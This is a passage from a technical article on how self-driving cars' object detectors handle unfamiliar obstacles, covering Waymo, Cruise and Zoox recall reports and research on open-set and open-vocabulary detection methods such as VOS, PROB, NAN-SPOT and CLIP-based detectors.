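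The causes of collisions with gates and chains are even harder to classify. Waymo recalled software on 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after some hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, none of which hurt anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how the system detected the object or how it responded. That description would fit a chain that was missing from the class list, too thin for the sensors, or detected but wrongly judged passable.

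### Objects that the software detected

In several other recalls, the software had detected the obstacle and a later stage made the mistake. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo taxi without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions that had to occur together:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
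- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The report does not define Waymo's term "damage score," but it appears to mean an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Here the estimate was badly wrong for a solid pole, and the map did not make up for the error. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

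In a similar failure in 2026, a Waymo taxi detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because the software had already detected the hazard.

Two recalls concerned predictions about familiar vehicles. One followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023, when a Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle and a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup several minutes later. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Rare objects can matter more for a fleet than for individual human drivers because, if every car runs the same software, a second car is likely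 to repeat the first one's error.

In March 2023 a Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. It had detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software continued to estimate the front section's movement and predicted that the rear would follow it forwards, even though the bus was slowing down. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi therefore braked too late. The label may have been correct, and the error came from a prediction based on a part of the bus that the car could no longer detect.

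It is less clear whether a fixed class list contributed to Waymo's 2026 recall over freeway construction zones. In May, seven of its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the taxis giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Some class lists include cones, but a detector that recognises each cone may still not recognise that a row of them closes a lane.

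### What the public records leave out

The table sorts these cases by the most likely type of failure and shows how much the public documents reveal about detection and labels.

| Case | Most likely type | Did the software detect the object? | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe pedestrian | Unstable label, then prediction and braking rules | Yes | Every change |
| Florida trailer | Listed class in an unfamiliar view | Not as a braking target | None |
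| Taiwan truck | Possibly a listed class in an unfamiliar position | Unknown | None |
| Cruise pedestrian | Listed class in an unfamiliar position | On and off | Partial |
| Zoox, person lying down | Unfamiliar position or blind spot | It could stop detecting the person | None |
| Volvo kangaroos (trials) | Animal outside the original design | Unreliably | None |
| Zoox smoke | Hazard without a clear object | Unclear | None |
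| Waymo gates and chains | Detection or response | Unclear | None |
| Waymo utility pole | Judged harmless, plus a map error | Yes | Low damage score, but no class |
| Waymo flood | Planning | Yes | Potentially impassable water |
| Waymo towed pickup | Prediction | Yes | None |
| Cruise bus | Prediction | Yes | Articulated vehicle, in two sections |
| Waymo construction zones | Recognition or planning | Unclear | None |

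Darkness is not the stated cause in any of these cases, although both pedestrian crashes happened at night. In Tempe, the woman became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar had detected her more than three seconds earlier. The NTSB found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appeared in the dashcam video.

None of the official documents plainly attributes a crash to a class missing from the detector's list, but they are too vague to show whether such crashes are rare. Part 573 reports, which US manufacturers must file for a recall, have a field for the cause. Of the seven Waymo and Zoox reports described here, six leave it empty or enter "NR", for "not reported". The seventh, on the person lying beside a Zoox taxi, largely repeats the description of the defect. None of the seven gives the labels or confidence scores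 that the software produced.

Manufacturers write their own recall reports and have little reason to publish more about their software than the rules require. The recall report Cruise filed after one of its cars hit a bus is more informative than most, because the company explained step by step how the software's prediction failed. But outsiders cannot check that account without the vehicle's data.

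Better-documented cases are also rare because they take so much work. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. After the San Francisco crash, a law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for an investigation that Cruise (2024) published. It mainly examined what the company had told regulators. The engineering firm Exponent wrote the technical analysis, and the public version omits some details, including which direction the pedestrian was moving when the first car hit her.

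Crash and recall records are also a biased sample. If a detector misses a mattress in the next lane, or labels a cow "cyclist" but the car stops anyway, there is no crash and usually no public report. Recalls cover only problems that a company or regulator considered serious enough to recall, and the records do not include the number of similar objects the cars handled correctly. So the share of recalls that involve labelling errors cannot be used to estimate how often detectors make them.

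Manufacturers could settle some of the unclear cases by replaying sensor recordings through the same version of the detector and keeping the boxes that the threshold normally removes. Uber's test with newer software shows that a company can replay a crash this way, but manufacturers are not asked for the results on the recall form.

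## Giving the detector an "unknown" answer

Most closed-set detectors have no equivalent of the "other" label in Uber's software. Researchers have tried to add an "unknown" answer in two ways. Rescoring methods check the boxes that a detector has reported and change some labels to "unknown". Objectness methods also search for unlisted objects in regions that the detector would discard as background.

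### Rescoring the reported boxes

The simplest rescoring method marks a box as unknown if its highest softmax score is too low. This doesn't help much with the cow, which scores 0.67 for "cyclist", as high as many real cyclists in poor light.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax throws away. Their energy score is

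E = −T × log(sum of e^(z/T) over the listed classes)

where z is a class's raw score and T is a temperature, normally 1. Familiar objects should have low energy, so it is easier to work with −E, which should be high for them. The cow's raw scores for the four listed classes were 3.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Their exponentials add up to about 45, and the natural logarithm of 45 is 3.8, so −E is 3.8.

Suppose a real cyclist's raw scores, including the one for background, are all 3 points higher than the cow's. Softmax gives both 0.67 for "cyclist", but −E is 6.8 for the cyclist and 3.8 for the cow. With a threshold of 5, the detector keeps the cyclist's label and labels the cow "unknown".

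Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10. A familiar picture had a softmax score of 1.0 and a −E of 11.2, while a picture of a house number had a softmax score of 0.99 and a −E of 7.1. They set the threshold for each method so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. Across six collections of unfamiliar pictures, an average of 51% passed with softmax and 33% with energy.

They argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the raw score of the correct class. Training only tends to lower the energy, since the training penalty doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. Like temperature scaling, energy can't separate two objects with the same raw scores.

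Another option is to measure how far an object's features lie from those of the listed classes. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a feature averages 10 for cyclists and the cow has 16. The gap is three standard deviations if the standard deviation for cyclists is 2, but only one if it is 6.

### Training on artificial outliers

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, trained the detector to keep the energies of familiar and unfamiliar objects apart. Collecting pictures of every possible unfamiliar object is impossible, so they generated artificial ones as lists of features:

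1. During training, the method stores the features of 1,000 recent objects from each class and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them.
2. It draws 10,000 random points from each distribution and keeps the least likely one as an artificial outlier, just beyond the edge of the class.
3. It runs the outliers through the detector's last layer to get raw scores, and computes their energy.
4. A small added network learns to turn energy into a probability that an object is familiar. The training penalty pushes this probability up for real objects and down for outliers.

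When the detector is running, any reported box with a low probability becomes "unknown". Du and colleagues set each method to accept 95% of familiar boxes. The table shows the share of boxes on unfamiliar COCO pictures that each method still accepted as familiar.

| Method | Detector trained on BDD100K | Detector trained on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 81% | 71% |
| Energy | 60% | 57% |
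| Feature distance | 58% | 96% |
| VOS | 44% | 48% |

Feature distance worked about as well as energy for the driving detector, but for the PASCAL VOC detector it was no better than random guessing, which would let 95% of unfamiliar objects through. VOS was the best of the four methods with both detectors, and mean average precision on the driving classes barely changed (31.3% with VOS, 31.2% without). Artificial outliers worked almost as well as real ones. With the PASCAL VOC detector, AUROC was 88.7% for VOS and 90.2% for a version trained on real pictures of other objects.

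### Why rescoring can't recover a dropped object

In the second cow picture, the threshold removed the box because its background score was high. Du and colleagues define their task as judging a box that the detector has predicted, so VOS has no box to judge here. This is why the share of dropped objects in FindMeIfYouCan hardly changed from one filter to the next.

Keeping every box and then applying the energy score would not solve the problem. The second cow has the same raw scores for the four listed classes as the first, so −E is 3.8 and the cow would correctly become "unknown". But a patch of tarmac would become "unknown" too, because its scores for the listed classes are even lower. Low scores mean that a region looks like none of the listed classes, which is true of both the cow and the road.

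Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evidential and Class Separable Open Set Object Detection*, found a partial way round this. Their detector treats e^z as the amount of evidence for each class, including background, and computes its uncertainty as

u = K / (total evidence + K)

where K is the number of classes. It marks a reported box as unknown if u is above 0.02. For regions that it would normally discard as background, the limit is 0.01. Applying the formula to the earlier raw scores shows how this works, although a detector trained in this way would produce different scores:

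| Region | Total evidence | u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cow | 49 | 0.092 | Unknown |
| Real cyclist, all scores 3 higher | 991 | 0.005 | Cyclist |
| Second cow, background at 4.5 | 135 | 0.036 | Unknown |
| Tarmac, background at 7 and the rest at 0 | 1,101 | 0.005 | Background |

The tarmac stays background because the evidence for background is strong, while the second cow is a weak example of every class. In Wang and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, checking the background regions as well as the reported boxes raised average precision for unknown objects from 12.7% to 16.6%, without changing the number of wrong labels. So the detector recovered some dropped objects, but 16.6% is still low, and the method can't recover an object that never got a candidate region.

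### Learning what unlisted objects look like

Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, tried to give the detector training examples of unknown objects without human labelling. Their detector, ORE, is based on Faster R-CNN. In each training picture, it takes the candidate regions that overlap no labelled object and labels those with the highest objectness scores "unknown". Researchers call these automatic labels pseudo-labels. An unlabelled cow in a field might then become an example of an unknown object instead of background.

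During training, ORE also pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart, with "unknown" as one of the classes. It then fits one curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects. It labels a new object "unknown" if the object's energy fits the second curve better.

With 20 listed classes, ORE reduced wrong labels from 13,396 to 8,234 without lowering accuracy on those classes. In one picture, it correctly marked elephants and zebras as unknown but labelled a giraffe "horse".

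Most of the improvement depends on the energy curves, since ORE made 12,064 errors without them. To fit those curves, Joseph and colleagues needed pictures in which people had labelled unknown objects. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* reports that ORE also continued to train on these pictures. In that paper's test without this extra training, ORE's mean average precision on the listed classes was 54.0% instead of 58.5%, and it marked many familiar objects as unknown. The pseudo-labels rely on objectness scores that the detector learned from listed classes, so they probably miss the objects that resemble those classes least.

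Zohar, Wang and Yeung (2022), in *PROB*, avoided pseudo-labels. Their detector has a separate objectness score, which it learns only from labelled objects. It fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the features of all its queries, whatever their class, and computes

objectness = e^(−d²)

where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the distribution. A region with d² = 0.1 gets 0.90, and one with d² = 3 gets 0.05. Training moves the labelled objects towards the centre but never pushes anything else away, so it doesn't penalise the detector for giving an unlabelled cow a high score. The detector multiplies objectness by its score for each class, including "unknown".

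PROB found 19.4% of the unknown objects in the standard test with 20 listed classes. OW-DETR, an earlier transformer detector that used pseudo-labels, found 7.5%, and ORE without its energy curves found 4.9%. PROB also made about half as many wrong labels as OW-DETR (5,195 against 10,240). A detector trained on labels for the unknown classes found 31.6%. PROB closed about half of the gap between OW-DETR and that detector, but still missed about four out of five unknown objects.

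### NAN-SPOT

ORE and PROB both require developers to retrain the detector. Zhang and colleagues suspected that an ordinary detector already contains useful signs of unlisted objects, and designed NAN-SPOT to extract them. It works in four steps:

1. A standard Deformable DETR, trained on COCO's 80 classes, processes the picture as usual. Each query produces a list of features, a score for each class and a box.
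2. NAN-SPOT calculates the "negative-aware norm" (NAN) of the features, which is the sum of their sizes divided by the number of features above zero. For example, the features 4, 0, 0 and 2 give 6/2 = 3, while 2, 1, 2 and 1 give 6/4 = 1.5. The total is the same, but a few strong responses count for more than many weak ones.
3. A random forest, which averages the answers of 100 small decision trees, estimates whether the box contains an object of any kind. Its inputs are the NAN, the highest class score, the area of the box and two distances from the edge of the picture.
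4. If the highest class score is above a threshold, the box keeps its listed label. If the class score is low but objectness is high, the box becomes "unknown". NAN-SPOT treats everything else as background.

The random forest needs the details of the box because NAN alone also gives high scores to tiny fragments and to boxes along the edge of the picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on COCO-Open, their relabelled version of COCO-Mixed. They had removed ambiguous pictures, such as one of a bowl of soup whose vegetables might count as separate objects, and added labels for things like traffic cones. A second annotator checked the work.

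On this set, NAN-SPOT found only slightly more unknown objects than PROB, but it made about a sixth as many wrong labels. Mean average precision on the listed classes was similar (49.3% and 48.4%). Training NAN-SPOT's added part took about a minute, while training PROB took 140 hours on a more powerful processor. However, NAN-SPOT's figure excludes the time spent training the original detector.

These are good results for such a small addition, but the comparison favours NAN-SPOT because its random forest learned from about 400 pictures with labelled unknown objects, and some of the same kinds of object may appear in COCO-Open. Although the method is named after the NAN, the NAN contributes less than the ordinary class score. Removing the NAN lowered recall for unknown objects from 39.2% to 37.4%, while removing the class score lowered it to 34.7%.

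The main gap for driving is that the published comparison gives no precision for the "unknown" boxes, so it doesn't show how often NAN-SPOT would report an obstacle where there is none. Zhang and colleagues also ran NAN-SPOT on road pictures from CODA but show only examples, in which it marked road barriers as unknown and PROB missed clearly visible cars.

### When the boxes on one object disagree

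A detector with an "unknown" answer can give one object two conflicting labels. For example, it might put two boxes around the cow, one labelled "cyclist" and one labelled "unknown". Non-maximum suppression usually compares only boxes of the same class, so it would keep both.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, designed a detector called OCSI-Net that makes one decision for the whole object:

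1. It links any two boxes with an IoU of at least 0.6, and treats each chain of linked boxes as one object.
2. It cuts that part out of the picture and blanks out everything outside the boxes.
3. A separate image network, DINOv3, converts the cut-out into features, and a small classifier computes a raw score for each listed class.
4. OCSI-Net rescales these scores and combines them with the same formula as −E. If the result is above a threshold, it deletes the "unknown" boxes in the group. Otherwise it deletes the boxes with listed labels.

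The researchers also gave more weight in training to boxes with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6, because small shifts in these boxes often flip the label between known and unknown. They tested the detector under Hosoya and colleagues' rule that unknown objects must belong to a named super-class. The table compares its average precision with that of OpenDet, the open-set detector it is based on.

| Super-class | Unknown objects, OpenDet | Unknown objects, OCSI-Net | Known objects, OpenDet | Known objects, OCSI-Net |
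|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 33.0% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Vehicles | 14.4% | 19.8% | 38.7% | 42.5% |
| Birds | 27.0% | 40.5% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Traffic signs | 9.9% | 13.0% | 51.8% | 51.3% |

The results for unknown objects improved in every super-class, and the results for known objects barely declined. But vehicles and traffic signs, the two super-classes most relevant to roads, still have the lowest scores.

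Much of the benefit of grouping the boxes seems to come from DINOv3. On the bird pictures, the change in training alone raised average precision for unknown objects from 27.0% to 35.3%. Adding the grouping step raised it to 40.5% with DINOv3, but only to about 36% with ResNet-50, an older and weaker image network. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv3's training pictures may have included some of the "unknown" kinds of object. DINOv3 also makes the detector slower.

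The OCSI-Net paper also describes several failures. If the cut-out of an unknown object looks like a listed class, OCSI-Net deletes the correct "unknown" box and keeps the wrong label. For the cow, that would leave "cyclist". When the evidence is weak, the method can delete too much and miss the object. Under the deletion rule, this could happen, for example, if every box on the cow has a listed label and the group as a whole looks unknown. The rule would then delete all the boxes and add nothing in their place, so the detector would miss the cow instead of mislabeling it.

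In crowded scenes, a chain of overlapping boxes can also join separate objects. Suppose three boxes of the same size stand in a row, each shifted by a quarter of its width from the one before. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.6, so all three form one group, although the IoU of the outer two is only 0.33. If one outer box contains a farmer and the other a cow, both get a single decision. A driving system might do better to keep both labels and have the planner allow for either.

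### How many familiar objects become "unknown"

A stricter filter catches more unfamiliar objects but also rejects more familiar ones. At the published setting for VOS on BDD100K, 5% of familiar boxes become "unknown", along with about 56% of the boxes on unfamiliar objects. Suppose a car's detector reports 1,000 boxes, ten of them on unfamiliar objects:

| Method | Unfamiliar objects marked "unknown" | Familiar objects marked "unknown" | Share of "unknown" labels that are correct |
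|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 2 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 4% |
| VOS | 6 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 10% |

Nine out of ten "unknown" labels would therefore go to ordinary cars, pedestrians and signs. On a street with 20 objects from the listed classes in view, the filter would reject an average of one per frame.

A pedestrian marked "unknown" still has a box, and the car should still stop for anything solid in its lane. But the planner loses the information that comes with the label, such as how pedestrians move and when they have right of way. Rescoring creates no new boxes, so it can't add phantom obstacles.

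Objectness methods can mistake background for unknown objects, because they report regions that the detector would have discarded. Recall alone is a poor guide to how well they work, as one of Zohar and colleagues' experiments shows. The researchers switched off the training step that moves labelled objects towards the centre of the distribution, which made the objectness score essentially random. Recall for unknown objects rose from 19.4% to 21.1%, because the detector now marked many patches of background as unknown, but mean average precision on the listed classes fell from 59.5% to 39.3%.

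NAN-SPOT's class-score threshold involves a similar trade-off. Raising the threshold turns more weak detections into "unknown", which increases recall for unknown objects but lowers accuracy on listed ones. Zhang and colleagues divided each of the two figures by its highest value, added them and chose the threshold, 0.25, that gave the largest sum. This treats a 10% relative loss on listed objects as equal to a 10% relative loss on unknown ones. A developer has no particular reason to accept that balance for a car, and might want a different one for a city centre than for a road through farmland.

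### What an "unknown" label leaves out

Even if it were always correct, an "unknown" label wouldn't indicate whether the object is about to move or how much damage a collision would do, which are two of the main things the planner normally infers from a class. A cow, a mattress and an empty plastic bag would all get the same label, although the cow is alive, the mattress is soft but bulky and the bag is harmless.

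A car can respond cautiously to an object without knowing what it is, just as a driver who sees a dark shape in the lane slows down first and identifies it later. This works well when the object is in the lane and still far away. Gentle braking is then enough, so an unnecessary stop does little harm unless another vehicle is close behind.

The reply is weaker for objects beside the road, where the car has to decide whether they might move into its path. If the car is two seconds away, a clearance of 2 metres is enough for a walking cow. If the planner allows for an animal running at 5 m/s, it needs 10 metres, which would include both pavements on many streets. The car would have to slow down for every unlisted object there, such as a litter bin, and for familiar objects the filter had wrongly rejected. Measuring an object's speed helps only once it has started to move.

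An "unknown" label is therefore useful only if developers also design the planner to handle it. Uber's assumption that "other" objects would stay still was close to the opposite of caution. A safer design would need at least these rules:

- Keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes to or from "unknown".
- Take size, height and speed from the sensors instead of assuming typical values for a class.
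- Allow for movement into the lane, even if the object is standing still.
- Ease off early, and brake hard only when the evidence of an obstacle in the car's path is strong.
- Pass on the class scores along with the label. "Unknown, but most like a cyclist" tells the planner more than "unknown" alone.

The "unknown" label is also useful after the drive. Joseph and colleagues intended people to review the objects their detector marked as unknown, name the important ones and add them to the class list. A developer could find cows this way and train the next version to recognise them. But annotators would see only the objects the detector had marked, so any it dropped would stay off the list unless someone found them another way.

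## Detectors and driving models that use language instead of a fixed list

To add "cow" to a closed-set detector, a developer has to label cows in training pictures and train the detector again. With an open-vocabulary detector, someone only has to add the word to a typed list of names. The detector then looks for everything on the list, including kinds of object that nobody drew boxes around in the training pictures.

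### How the detector compares regions with names

Most of these detectors rely on a network such as CLIP, whose developers trained it on a huge number of pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP computes an embedding, or list of numbers, for text as well as for pictures. Training pulls a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption, so a photograph of a mattress ends up close to the word "mattress". Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, describe how a detector uses this:

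1. It converts each typed name into an embedding, often inside a phrase such as "a photo of a mattress".
2. It proposes regions of the picture and computes an embedding for each one.
3. It measures the similarity between the region and every name, usually as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. It gives the region the name with the highest similarity.

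The similarities tend to lie close together, so CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor before comparing them. With invented similarities for a mattress in the lane, a factor of 100 and softmax, the scores are:

| Name | Similarity | Score without "mattress" on the list | Score with "mattress" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian | 0.17 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
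| Cyclist | 0.16 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Mattress | 0.25 | | 0.98 |

Typing one extra word corrects the label without new pictures or retraining. Without that word, the detector labels the object a car, with a score of 0.72.

### Objects that nobody named

An open-vocabulary detector still has a class list at run time. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) formally defines the task this way, requiring every output label to come from the vocabulary that the user supplies. This list is much easier to change than a closed-set detector's, but it is also finite while the car is moving.

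When an object's name is missing from the list, the detector can still mislabel or miss the object. The mattress above was mislabeled. A detector that scores each name separately with a sigmoid might instead give the mattress a low score for all four names and drop it. Many open-vocabulary detectors also compare each region with an extra embedding for background. If the region matches that embedding best, the detector misses the object, just as Faster R-CNN does when its background class scores highest.

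Miller and colleagues tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO pictures. They ran each picture twice, first with all 80 class names and then without the names of the objects in it. In the second run every detection was an error, since nothing on the list was in the picture. Each detector made between about 113,000 and 1.5 million of these errors, or 20 to 300 per picture.

Those totals are inflated because the researchers applied no score threshold, but no threshold worked well. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections from the first run, at best about one in five of the remaining boxes was correct. With one strict enough that 95% of the remaining boxes were correct, even the best detector lost more than half of its correct detections. These detectors are several years old, but *OOVDet* (2026), which proposes a way to reject unnamed objects, reports that its own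 baseline often gave such objects names from its list with high confidence.

Open-vocabulary detectors are still much better than fixed-class detectors when the list is good. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to paint random objects onto real roads. Faster R-CNN, a fixed-class detector, scored less than 2.5% on a measure similar to average precision, far below every open-vocabulary detector tested. The paper attributes the gap to the broad knowledge open-vocabulary detectors get from pictures and text. But they also had blind spots. In one street scene, Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, kept missing objects in the lower right corner, whatever they were.

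### Longer lists and different wordings

Trying to cover unfamiliar objects by adding every noun in the dictionary may make a model less reliable. Miller and colleagues gave image classifiers more and more related names from WordNet, a database of English words, and the classifiers became less accurate and worse at separating known objects from unknown ones.

The more names a detector can choose from, the more likely it is that a wrong one will match best. As a rough calculation, if each wrong name independently has a 0.1% chance of matching a region better than the right name does, at least one will do so about 0.4% of the time with four wrong names and about 63% of the time with 1,000.

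A developer can also add decoys to match objects that fit none of the real names. Miller and colleagues used random strings such as "braxl" and random embeddings. For one detector, OV-DETR, 100 random strings cut the errors by 84% and lowered mAP only from 43.0% to 40.1%. For another, RegionCLIP, five random embeddings removed 99% of the errors, but mAP fell from 44.6% to 27.0% because the decoys also matched real objects. They found no common feature that predicts which detectors benefit. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, instead flag parts of a road picture that match none of the known classes, which is similar to letting a detector answer "unknown".

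The wording of the prompt also affects what these detectors find. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors with different wordings for the same class, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". On one set of 30 classes, Grounding DINO's average precision was 65% with the best wording for each class and 35% with the worst. OWLv2, the most stable of the four, lost only about five points. In one picture, OWL-ViT put the same box around a person for the prompts "person" and "human", but it scored the box 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human", so a threshold of 0.10 would discard the detection when the prompt is "human".

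Combining the results of several wordings helped in some of these tests, but no method of combining them was best for every detector and dataset. Developers can test the wording of a known class in advance, but not the wording for an object that nobody has thought of.

### Asking for any hazard

Instead of listing objects, a developer could type a general term such as "obstacle" or "hazard", but appearance alone doesn't determine whether an object fits the term. A mattress lying in the lane is an obstacle, but it is just cargo if it is strapped to a truck, and people who caption a picture of one will mostly call it a mattress.

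Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested catch-all prompts on COOOL, a collection of about 200 dashcam videos with unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing the road. They ran CLIP on whole frames, without bounding boxes. They compared each frame's similarity to a phrase such as "a hazard in the roadway ahead" with its similarity to one such as "normal driving scene", and flagged a hazard if the difference passed a threshold. They added ordinary driving footage so that about half of the frames had no hazards.

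They scored the timing with an IoU over time instead of area, once for the stretches with a hazard and once for those without.

| Prompt | Overlap with hazard periods | Overlap with normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| General hazard | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Low visibility | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Animal | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Road debris | 0.23 | 0.90 |

The general prompt covered hazards fairly well but raised many false alarms. The prompt "animal" did better, which is encouraging for detecting animals such as cows. "Road debris" did badly, probably because CLIP shrinks the image, which removes detail from small objects.

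Greer and colleagues also combined the prompts into warning systems. One raised an alarm when any of seven specific prompts passed its threshold. It caught the hazard in 96% of the hazard videos but gave false alarms in 66% of the normal clips. Requiring the general prompt and at least one specific prompt to agree lowered the detection rate to 92% and the false alarm rate to 30%. That is still far too many false alarms for automatic braking, and even this result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the hazard videos. The signal also doesn't show where the hazard is, so a car could use it to slow down but not to steer.

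Wording affected the scores here too. For construction zones, "road work ahead" paired with "a road with nothing unusual" scored 0.56 on a combined measure, while "construction zone" paired with "a clear lane with no hazard" scored 0.31.

Larger vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in sentences, but smaller ones do so unreliably. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models on 500 road pictures from Bangladesh. They correctly judged whether a major hazard was present 88% to 89% of the time, but always answering "yes" would have scored 89%. When they had to choose the main hazard from twelve categories, none reached 40% accuracy. The two models whose names include their size have about eight billion parameters or fewer, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models, which are harder to run in a car.

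### Good boxes with the wrong names

In *OV3D-Bench*, Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026) tried to separate position errors from naming errors. They tested seven detectors that estimate 3D boxes, five of them open-vocabulary, on seven datasets, of which KITTI, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 show roads. For every image, they gave each detector all the class names in the dataset.

Many earlier tests gave the detector only the names of objects that were in the picture, information that a car on the road cannot have. This hides wrong labels, because a detector cannot label a car as a truck if "truck" is not on the list. Testing the detector DetAny3D this way raised its average precision for trucks on KITTI from 26.7% to 37.4%, with no change to the detector.

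The researchers then compared mAP with the share of objects that had a roughly correct box under any name. On Argoverse 2, which has 27 fairly fine-grained classes, the results were:

| Detector | Objects with a roughly correct box | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| OVMono3D | 27.9% | 2.3% |
| WildDet3D | 32.6% | 4.8% |
| Cube R-CNN with new names from SigLIPv2 | 28.6% | 11.1% |

Gladkova and colleagues conclude that naming objects is now a bigger problem than finding them. The gap in the table exaggerates the difference, because mAP also penalises false boxes, requires more accurate positions and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Finding objects is also still a problem when a detector misses two thirds of them.

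Their examples support the conclusion more directly. Five detectors drew a good box around the same ordinary vehicle and gave it names such as "truck", "truck cab" and "railed vehicle". Most of these mistakes, like calling a cow a horse, should make little difference to a planner. When the researchers grouped all the classes into nine broad categories, vehicles and people stayed in the right category about 97% of the time. Barricades were the exception. The detectors labeled 12% of those with a good box as people, which could make a car stop and wait for a barricade to move.

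In the experiment in the last row of the table, Gladkova and colleagues kept the boxes from Cube R-CNN, a detector with a fixed list. They cut out each region and used SigLIPv2, a network similar to CLIP, to assign a new name from the dataset's list. This did better on Argoverse 2 than the detectors designed for open vocabularies, and it was much less sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced "car" with "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car" and made the same change to the other names, WildDet3D's mAP on KITTI fell from 18.6% to 5.4%, while the renamed boxes lost less than two points. But like the filters that mark boxes "unknown", renaming cannot recover an object that has no box.

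### Blur, distance and computing time

A mattress 100 metres away covers few pixels, and naming it in a text prompt doesn't give the detector any more visual detail. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) pixelated, blurred or distorted COCO pictures and measured what share of its original accuracy each of six open-vocabulary detectors kept. On pixelated pictures, GLIP-T's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 26.2%, or 56% of the original. The large version of YOLO-World, which its developers designed for speed, kept only 22% of its accuracy, while the largest version of GLEE kept about 85%.

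How much accuracy a detector lost on poor-quality images depended largely on the part of its network that processes the image. Detectors with similar image networks lost similar amounts, even when their other parts and their training differed. Accuracy fell most for small objects. Describing the poor image quality in the text prompt made almost no difference, so better prompts are unlikely to help a car detect objects in fog.

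Pathak and colleagues also found that adapting these detectors to driving can make them worse on other datasets. Retraining all of GLIP-T on BDD100K raised its average precision on that dataset from 31.4% to 66.4%, but its score on COCO's everyday objects fell from 46.6% to 3.0%. The detector still accepted any word but could no longer find most of what the words described. A developer who fine-tunes an open-vocabulary detector on ten road classes may therefore end up with nearly a closed-set detector. Adding a small trainable part and leaving the original network unchanged was a better compromise, scoring 45.1% on BDD100K and 43.2% on COCO.

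Speed is another constraint. Gladkova and colleagues measured processing times of 224 to 583 milliseconds per picture on an H100, a data-centre processor. A car at 72 km/h travels 4.5 to 11.7 metres in that time. At ten frames per second, a detector has 100 milliseconds per picture, and a car's processor must also run other tasks. Faster open-vocabulary detectors exist, but YOLO-World's results on pixelated pictures suggest that some of them give up robustness for speed.

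### Ranking regions instead of naming them

Even if a detector correctly reports "mattress", someone must already have decided how the car's planner should respond to mattresses, and to every other object on the list. The system in *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives every pixel of a road image two ranks instead of naming objects. One rank is for drivability and the other is for vulnerability, which here means how serious a collision would be.

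| Rank | Drivability | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The car's own lane | |
| 5 | A lane the car may legally change into | |
| 4 | Road in the same direction that it may not legally reach | People, cyclists and animals |
| 3 | Road behind a red light | Cars, trucks and buses |
| 2 | Ground beside the road, for emergencies | Walls and buildings |
| 1 | Oncoming lane | Light obstacles and roadside structures |
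| 0 | Nowhere to drive, including occupied space | Nothing to hit |

A cow in the lane should get 0 for drivability and 4 for vulnerability. A mattress would presumably get 0 and 1.

VOLA starts from Qwen3.5, a vision-language model that normally answers in text. The model divides a picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and computes a list of features for each square. VOLA takes these features from layer 19 of 32, before the model produces any words. A small added network combines them with finer detail from the picture, sharpens the edges of objects and chooses the highest-scoring rank for each pixel.

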